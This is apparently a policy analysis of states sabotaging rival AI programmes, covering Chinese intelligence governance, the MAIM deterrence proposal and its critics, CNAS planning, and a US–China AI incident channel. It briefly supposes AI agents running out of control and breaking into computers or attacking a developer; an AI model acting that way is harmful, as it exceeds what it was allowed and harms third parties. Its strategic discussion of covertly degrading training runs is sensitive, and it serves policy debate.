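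The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, directs national technology policy for the party but has no known authority over spies. It could still influence a decision on sabotage, because its members presumably advise Xi on how far China is behind in AI and whether it can catch up without help.

Xi Jinping, or a small group around him, would probably have to approve a destructive attack on a leading American AI developer. No public document describes the procedure, so this is an inference from how the Chinese Communist Party works. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 allows intelligence agencies to use necessary means at home and abroad, and requires them to supervise themselves. It does not require them to inform the National People's Congress, a legislature of nearly 3,000 deputies that meets in full for about a week or two each year.

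Approval from the top may be less common for intrusions. After documents from i-Soon, a private Chinese hacking company, were leaked in 2024, American prosecutors alleged that it had sometimes broken into computers on its own initiative and then offered the stolen data for sale. They also alleged that its customers included at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the police. If they are right, a hacker could break into an American AI company without anyone in Beijing having approved it. Some time after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, President Biden said that Xi had not known where it was. Biden may have been giving Xi an excuse, but American officials evidently thought it possible that Xi did not know what his own agencies were doing.

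It is also unclear what happens in China after a covert operation fails. Ma Jian, a former vice minister of state security, received a life sentence in 2018 for bribery and similar offences, not for a failed operation. China has never published an inquiry into a covert operation abroad. The party can punish officials more harshly than Britain or Israel would, but they may fear disloyalty charges more than the consequences of a reckless plan.

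### Stated priorities in Chen Yixin's article

Chen's article of 13 September 2026 is the best recent statement of the ministry's worries about AI. It appeared in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, and listed six risks. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first was AI's effect on political security, ahead of cyberattacks. Chen feared that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. The other risks, according to Martin, included espionage, American technology controls and the use of AI in war.

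The article suggests that the ministry, at least in its public statements, puts keeping the party in power ahead of competing with the United States. It is not evidence of what the ministry does abroad, because Chen did not discuss China's own cyber operations, which Beijing routinely denies, and no intelligence chief would publish a plan to sabotage a rival. Leaked documents that Martin mentions appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. They are better evidence of capability than Chen's article, but they don't show that China has planned an attack on an AI programme.

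### What might restrain China

China's reliance on imported chips gives it a reason to be cautious about sabotage. Chen's ministry is reportedly helping to obtain advanced American chips, and a destructive attack on an American developer would probably lead Washington to pursue smugglers harder and cut off Chinese access to computing rented abroad. This restraint will weaken as Chinese chips improve. Tighter American controls also weaken it, because they leave China with less access to lose.

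China could also suffer from retaliation, because it has large data centres and its companies want foreigners to use their AI models. Martin notes that analysts see the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards. If the United States proved that China had secretly corrupted American models, foreign businesses might wonder whether Chinese models were safe to use.

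Rivalry between agencies could restrain sabotage or encourage it. The army might oppose an attack by the ministry that would expose its own access to American networks, much as the CIA might oppose an attack by Cyber Command. But agencies that compete for Xi's approval may also propose bolder operations, and the large number of i-Soon's customers suggests that competition has increased hacking. Xi's purges may also make officers hesitate to tell him that a plan is too risky. In January 2026, for example, the authorities announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general under Xi.

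Perhaps the most important restraint is what Chinese leaders believe about AI. A leader who expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power within two years might risk a great deal to delay an American company, but one who sees AI mainly as a way to improve factories and public services has little reason to. China's public policy fits the second view better. The government's "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, focuses on spreading the use of AI and aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of some applications by 2027. However, Xi's private view may differ, and it could change quickly if an American model found serious weaknesses in Chinese military networks.

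### Are democracies more constrained?

| | Britain | Israel | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A secretary of state, probably with the prime minister for a major attack | The prime minister; the government or security cabinet if war is almost certain | Not public; probably Xi or a small group around him |
| Who is told outside the executive | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner afterwards; a parliamentary committee if ministers agree | A Knesset subcommittee, in secret and at an unknown stage | Nobody, as far as is known |
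| Who can object beforehand | Other ministers, officials and government lawyers | Ministers and the heads of the army and intelligence services | Senior party, military and intelligence officials |
| After a failure | Inquiries by judges or legislators, sometimes without access to key witnesses | Resignations, and a commission if the government agrees | Possible party discipline; no published inquiry |

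The public rules in Britain, Israel and China give only limited support to the common claim that democracies are more constrained than autocracies in using covert action. No one outside the executive in any of the three countries has a clear right to stop an attack in advance. Britain and Israel have judges, legislators and journalists who may investigate later, and a minister who expects a judge to read the file has a reason to refuse a plan that would be hard to defend. This distinguishes them from China, but only if someone learns that the operation took place.

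The best statistical evidence of restraint comes from the United States, where *Secret but Constrained* found that Cold War presidents started fewer covert operations when the other party controlled Congress. The finding may not apply to Britain or Israel, where the opposition seldom controls the legislature because governments normally need a parliamentary majority to stay in power.

The Council on Foreign Relations attributes 77 per cent of the operations on its public list of suspected state-sponsored cyber operations since 2005 to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is limited evidence that democracies carry out less sabotage, because most of the operations were espionage and the companies that discover them are mostly Western, with mostly Western customers. If the list included 30 per cent of the four autocracies' operations but only 10 per cent of everyone else's, the autocracies'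 true share would be about 53 per cent. These detection rates are invented, but they show how much the result depends on which companies are looking for operations.

The best-documented acts of sabotage against strategic programmes, such as Stuxnet and the killing of Iranian scientists, are the work of democracies or widely attributed to them. This does not prove that democracies are less restrained, because outsiders learn more about their operations, both from officials who talk to journalists and from archives that eventually open. The United States and Israel also faced a hostile country's nuclear programme, and Israel had far more reason than Britain to attack one. Britain, Israel and China have such different enemies that comparing the three cannot separate the effect of democracy from that of circumstances.

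There are no cases of AI sabotage to count yet. The most useful evidence would be a record of attacks that leaders considered and rejected. Historians know that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s because it later declassified the documents. China has released nothing comparable about its intelligence services, so outsiders can't tell whether Xi has rejected a plan to sabotage American AI or nobody has proposed one.

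## Whether secret sabotage can deter a rival

Secret sabotage can slow a rival down, but it cannot deter a rival that doesn't expect it. If Xi Jinping secretly approved a plan to sabotage American AI, developers in the United States who didn't know about it would work just as they would if he had rejected it. This is a problem for MAIM, a deterrence proposal that relies partly on methods governments normally hide.

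### The proposal of March 2025

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the two fears described earlier, that a rival might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They add that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage because they depend on large data centres that nobody can hide. They conclude that each state should expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to race ahead, and should therefore hold back.

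*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, already describes the relationship between AI powers. It also claims that governments should work to make this relationship more stable. Delaney, of the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls these claims "descriptive" and "normative" MAIM in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Someone could accept one claim and reject the other, for instance by thinking that states will threaten each other's data centres but that it would be much better if they didn't.

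The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) imitates mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker afterwards. Strategists call that deterrence by punishment. MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because the threat is to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

The proposal lists increasingly severe actions. The last column of the table is an inference about what the target would know and isn't part of the proposal.

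| Step | Example | What the target would probably know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages | Nothing, unless it catches the spies |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading a training run | That the model is disappointing, but perhaps not that anyone caused it |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's power | That someone attacked it, and probably who |
| Physical strike | Bombing a data centre | Who attacked it and why |
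| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets unrelated to AI | That the attacker accepts a serious risk of war |

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to limit escalation. States should explain the escalation ladder publicly in advance, as the strategist Herman Kahn did for nuclear war, so that a rival does not mistake an attack on one AI project for the start of a general war. They should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike kills fewer people. They should also distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and eventually agree to inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets.

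### What the rival has to believe

Suppose a race to superintelligence costs a government 1 unit and the prize is worth 5. If the government thinks a rival has a chance *q* of stopping the project, the expected value of the prize is 5(1 − *q*), so it will race unless it puts *q* above 80 per cent. If the rival could stop nine projects in ten, but has hidden this ability so that the government puts *q* at 30 per cent, the government will race. It will then probably lose its investment, and the rival will have to carry out an attack it would have preferred only to threaten.

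Adding a punishment makes the threat more effective. If being stopped also brings a penalty worth 5, such as wider hostilities, the government races only if 5(1 − *q*) is more than 1 + 5*q*, so it holds back once *q* is above 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the threat of a failed project alone is a weak deterrent when the prize is large, and weaker still if sabotage only delays the project. Imposing a large penalty, though, requires open action, which needs far more political support at home than a hidden attack.

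Syria shows how a legislature can weaken an open threat. In August 2012 President Obama warned that using chemical weapons there would cross a "red line". After a sarin attack near Damascus a year later, he asked Congress to authorise air strikes, but the House soon looked likely to refuse. Congress never voted, because Syria agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons in a deal that Russia had proposed. The threat may have helped bring about that deal, but President Assad could see that Obama would find it difficult to carry out.

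A president could authorise covert sabotage through a finding, which Congress does not vote on and cannot veto. Most members would not know about it. A rival that understood this could not count on American politics to protect it. But voters would not know about the threat either, so they could not punish the president for failing to carry it out. Domestic politics therefore weakens secret threats the least, although these are also the hardest threats for a rival to detect or believe.

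The rival also has to believe that it will be left alone if it stops. A developer that abandons its most ambitious project and then suffers an ordinary software failure may conclude that the sabotage never ended. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China attacks American AI projects while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI. Each side would need to be able to check what the other is doing, and secret sabotage makes trust harder to build.

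### Threatening without revealing the weapon

A government can try to make its threat known to the rival's leaders but not to the public. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argued in *Covert Communication* (2017) that covert operations can show resolve, because the other side's intelligence services notice them and understand that they are costly and risky. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in Geneva the previous December had indirectly linked intrusions into American ports, water utilities and other infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. Most of the American delegation took this as an admission and a warning. Beijing continued to deny responsibility in public.

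A private threat has one advantage as a deterrent, since the target can give in without humiliation. In 1962 President Kennedy promised to remove American missiles from Turkey to help settle the Cuban missile crisis, and kept the promise secret because voters might have seen it as weakness. A government that received a private warning about an AI project could similarly say that it was slowing down for safety reasons. But thousands of employees and investors would notice if a leading American company slowed down, and someone might well reveal the real reason. A newspaper reported the Geneva warning within four months.

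The Geneva message was also ambiguous. If officials in the same room can disagree about what a threat means, a vaguer signal sent through malware could easily fail.

Demonstrating the ability to sabotage a rival would make the threat clearer, but the rival might still doubt that the country's leader supports it. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's electricity grid. National Security Council officials told the newspaper that they had no security concerns about publication, which suggests that they may have wanted Russia to know. But the newspaper also reported that President Trump had probably not been told about the operation in any detail, and Trump called the article "a virtual act of treason". Russian officials would have had trouble telling whether he supported the threat.

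Demonstrations also use up the capability they reveal. If American hackers left a harmless file in a Chinese developer's training system to show they could reach it, the developer would look for the way in and close it. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), argued that revealing a secret capability makes more sense if the rival cannot easily counter it and the owner has others to fall back on. A rival can usually counter access to a particular network easily. With the 5 per cent monthly chance of discovery assumed earlier, the chance that the hackers still had access would fall to about half in little more than a year, and a warned developer would surely search harder.

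A government could also announce its policy but keep the means secret. Israel did roughly this after it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin's government declared that it would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Iran therefore had good reason to expect attacks on its nuclear programme, and it later suffered Stuxnet and the killing of its scientists. It kept enriching uranium and built a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. The policy and the attacks may have made Iran more cautious about taking the last steps towards a bomb, but they didn't persuade it to give up enrichment.

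If a democracy announces its policy, legislators and voters can debate what would justify sabotage without learning how the government would do it. The announcement would also give the president something to lose by not acting. But sabotage would be harder to deny, since China would probably blame the United States for every unexplained failure in a Chinese data centre.

### Red lines and the power to stop a project

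Several critics doubted that MAIM would work even if states made their threats openly. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that the proposal did not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence. States had not agreed which steps towards superintelligence would trigger an attack, and he doubted that an attack could stop a determined country from making further progress.

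The second objection is convincing for covert sabotage. In the model of strikes on American and Chinese compute, even an enormous open campaign shortly before superintelligence caused a delay of no more than three years, and a hidden attack would normally cause a much shorter one. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that a state may repeat its attacks or escalate. That would rely increasingly on open force, which would make MAIM more credible but much less secret.

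The problem of red lines arises partly because AI can improve gradually. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can reach a dangerous AI system through many small steps. If the country's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by only about 8 per cent in a typical month, and a rival has no obvious reason to act in any particular month. Delaney calls the deliberate use of such small steps "salami-slicing".

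In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics. They focused on one especially dangerous development, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a better one. They also argued that deterrence can work without exact red lines. Delaney illustrates this with Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know exactly what would make NATO shoot one down, but the possibility makes it more careful.

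The NATO example supports vague red lines better than it supports secret attacks. Everyone would know if NATO shot down a Russian aircraft, so Russia could learn from it. If hackers ruined a training run and the engineers blamed a software fault, the developer would start again.

Delaney describes another reply, that a state can make its red lines clear by escalating gradually, but this faces the same difficulty. China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would give the United States time to negotiate before anyone fired a missile. This could work well if American officials recognised the first attacks as Chinese. If they didn't, they might miss the warnings China thought it had sent. China could avoid this by privately admitting to the attacks, though it would then have to trust the United States not to publish the admission or retaliate.

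Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) emphasised how hard it is to monitor AI projects and to attribute attacks on them. A state that wants to stop a dangerous AI project has to know that it exists and how advanced it is, and the victim of an attack has to know who was responsible. A satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

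Hendrycks and Khoja rely largely on espionage to solve the first of these problems. This is reasonable up to a point, because leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have struggled to keep secrets. Spies could probably learn that a company had started a very large training run, but they would have more trouble learning whether the resulting model would be decisive, since its own developers may not know.

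Even fairly good intelligence could produce false alarms regularly. Suppose analysts assess 20 harmless training runs a year, with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging each one dangerous. The chance of at least one false alarm a year would be about 64 per cent. Acting on false alarms would damage harmless projects and weaken deterrence, because a country that suffers sabotage even when it avoids dangerous training runs has less reason to avoid them.

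Poor attribution matters less to a state that only wants to slow its rival, and can even help, because a victim that doesn't know whom to blame can't easily retaliate. But it is a serious problem for deterrence, and better espionage by the attacker doesn't solve it.

### Staying vulnerable on purpose

MAIM depends on each side remaining able to damage the other's projects. Delaney writes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might want the United States to forgo "level 5" security, the standard meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. China could then see what American developers were doing and stop them with cyberattacks, which would make missile strikes less likely.

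It is hard to imagine a president explaining to voters why the government was deliberately leaving American companies open to Chinese hackers, who could steal model weights as easily as they could corrupt them. The companies would also have reason to object, since customers and investors expect them to protect their products. MAIM's supporters can reply that ordinary security would still stop criminals and terrorists, who are far less capable than China's intelligence services.

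Americans have accepted vulnerability for the sake of deterrence before. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that neither side could attack and expect to survive the response. The Senate approved it 88–2, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But the treaty also bound the Soviet Union, and satellites could check whether either side was building a large missile defence. Senators have much less reason to accept a secret understanding that lets China hack American companies, particularly if they can't check that Chinese companies are equally exposed.

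Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that a rival gains less by attacking it and American progress continues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches people at a wide range of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Resilience is close to the opposite of deliberate vulnerability, and it would be much easier to defend in public because legislators can openly pay for backup power and spare transformers. It would also weaken China's ability to stop an American project, so it would be a poor strategy for anyone who mainly fears that the United States will build something uncontrollable.

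### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's estimate makes it easier to see how much domestic politics could matter. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and China threatens it, although he notes that the roles could be reversed. He then gives a probability for each of three premises:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
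2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent.

Delaney is fairly confident about the first premise because he expects China to watch American AI closely. He also gives two reasons for doubt: even a superintelligence might not be able to disable all of China's nuclear weapons, and many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model will ever lead to superintelligence.

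For the second premise, he considers actions ranging from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs to assassinations and missile and nuclear strikes. China might attack because it could not trust an all-powerful United States to leave it alone. But it might hold back because it feared escalation or expected to catch up by copying American models. The six-month threshold would be hard to reach through secret sabotage. By the calculation given earlier, a hidden attack that disabled 5 per cent of a fast-growing country's compute would set it back only about three weeks.

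Delaney thinks the United States would probably back down because voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a decisive advantage over China. Politicians who see backing down as submission might still prevail, or American developers might carry on in underground data centres. He also argues that China could claim to have planted malicious code in American models even if it had not, and the US military might then hesitate to use them. The claim would be easy to make and hard to disprove, though China would give up some deniability by making it.

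Domestic politics could considerably change the numbers for the second and third premises. The table keeps the first premise at 70 per cent and lowers the others to invented values.

| | China attacks effectively | The United States then backs down | Effective attack, and the United States backs down | Effective attack, and the United States refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 60% | 60% | 25% | 17% |
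| Chinese leaders are more cautious | 40% | 60% | 17% | 11% |
| American leaders are less willing to back down | 60% | 40% | 17% | 25% |
| Both | 40% | 40% | 11% | 17% |

Delaney's result shrinks by the same amount whether Chinese leaders are more cautious or American leaders are less willing to back down, but the second is more dangerous. Chinese caution means fewer attacks of any kind, while American unwillingness to back down makes a confrontation between two nuclear powers the most likely result of an effective attack. A president who had promised voters to beat China to superintelligence could easily be that unwilling.

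Domestic pressure can also raise these probabilities. If hawks in Beijing raised the chance of an effective attack to 80 per cent, the overall probability would be about 34 per cent. Limits on the attacker do not always weaken deterrence, since a government that has to persuade sceptical colleagues before acting may be more believable when it makes a threat.

Delaney's multiplication doesn't require the three premises to be "largely independent", as he calls them, because the second probability is conditional on the first premise and the third is conditional on the first two. It does require 60 per cent to be a good estimate of how the United States would behave in the cases where China had decided to attack. Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

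Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that American leaders would back down, and that Chinese intelligence can partly tell whether they would. China attacks effectively in 80 per cent of cases if they would back down, and in 30 per cent if they would not. Overall it still attacks effectively in 60 per cent of cases, but the United States now backs down in 80 per cent of those, because China mostly attacks when it expects to succeed. This raises the result from 25 to about 34 per cent.

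The relationship could equally run the other way. An attack might make Americans so angry that leaders who would have compromised no longer can. Leaders in both countries may also conclude at the same time that superintelligence will be decisive, which would make China more willing to attack and the United States less willing to stop. If the chance of the United States backing down after an attack were only 30 per cent, the result would fall to about 13 per cent.

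Delaney presents the 25 per cent as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but it also requires the third premise, that the United States backs down after China's attacks. By his definition, the attacks have already caused that delay if the first two premises are true, which has a probability of 42 per cent. And if the threat worked perfectly, China would never need to attack, so the second premise would be false as written. Delaney recognises that the United States might avoid racing because it expected an attack, but the multiplication doesn't measure how likely this is.

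Secrecy would probably lower the estimate further, because the United States can hardly back down in response to an attack it doesn't know about. If it correctly identified hidden Chinese sabotage half the time, and never backed down otherwise, the estimate would fall from 25 per cent to about 13 per cent. The 50 per cent identification rate is invented, but any rate below 100 per cent would lower the estimate.

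### Planning in Washington

By August 2026 a mainstream Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was discussing the idea of stopping a Chinese AI project by force. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States and China would then do. It does not predict when AGI will arrive.

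At an online event, Stokes said the United States should start preparing for situations in which it might need extreme measures to stop China from achieving AGI. He mentioned state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He also wanted the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. News coverage of the event led with the extreme measures.

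The paper's nine formal recommendations are much more cautious, and none is to sabotage or bomb anything. The closest is an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. CNAS also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, tracking progress towards AGI, and setting up diplomatic channels with China.

An exercise seems a sensible way to find problems before a crisis. Officials might discover that they couldn't tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one, or that the Pentagon and the CIA disagreed about who should act. If China learned of the exercise, it would get some sense that the threat was serious without learning which networks American hackers had entered. But a Chinese official might mistake the rehearsal for a decision to attack, especially if the news coverage focused on bombing.

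The paper's account of China gives another reason for caution. It describes Chinese policy on AGI as a mixture of approaches, in which AGI is becoming more important but isn't yet the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. It also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. If Chinese leaders agreed, Delaney's first premise would be weaker. Lowering its probability from 70 to 40 per cent would reduce his overall estimate to about 14 per cent. Public American talk of striking data centres might instead strengthen the premise by persuading Chinese leaders that AGI must be worth a race.

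The paper also warns that AGI might arrive gradually and without outsiders being able to see it. The planned exercise would then have the same problem as MAIM, because American leaders might not know when to act.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis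 communications.

The announcement of the US-China communication channel for AI incidents left out most of the details the channel would need to work. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), it did not specify a starting date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what information the two sides would share.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the channel to deal with accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, suggested that it might be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States would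 therefore depend on its companies, and perhaps on Congress, to warn China reliably.

The channel could be very useful after a genuine accident, such as an attack by runaway American AI agents on a Chinese developer. Washington could quickly explain what had happened and hand over records for China to check before deciding whether to retaliate.

The channel would help much less with suspected sabotage, because guilty and innocent governments would both deny responsibility. If Chinese officials thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the United States had ruined a training run, an American denial alone should not change their estimate. Asking would also alert any saboteurs that China had noticed them. Evidence could change the estimate, but proving innocence might mean revealing what American intelligence was really doing in Chinese networks.

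The channel could also carry private threats, which might make it more useful for deterrence than for settling accusations. In October 2016 the Obama administration used a US-Russian line for cyber incidents to warn Moscow against interfering with the coming presidential election. American officials saw no sign that Russia altered any votes, though nobody can say whether the warning was the reason. A similar message to Beijing about an AI project would reach the right people and clearly come from the US government. But if either side used the channel mainly for threats, the other might become reluctant to use it to admit accidents.

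Progress since September has been slow. Before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, going by the Chinese government's summary of the meeting, but announced no major breakthrough.

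AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying after the talks that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both sides kept to it, a human could still order sabotage.

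Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng were due to lead the next round of the AI dialogue on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Public reports do not make clear whether that meeting took place or whether the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has publicly proposed using the channel to discuss sabotage of AI programmes, which would be awkward because each would have to discuss operations it denies carrying out.
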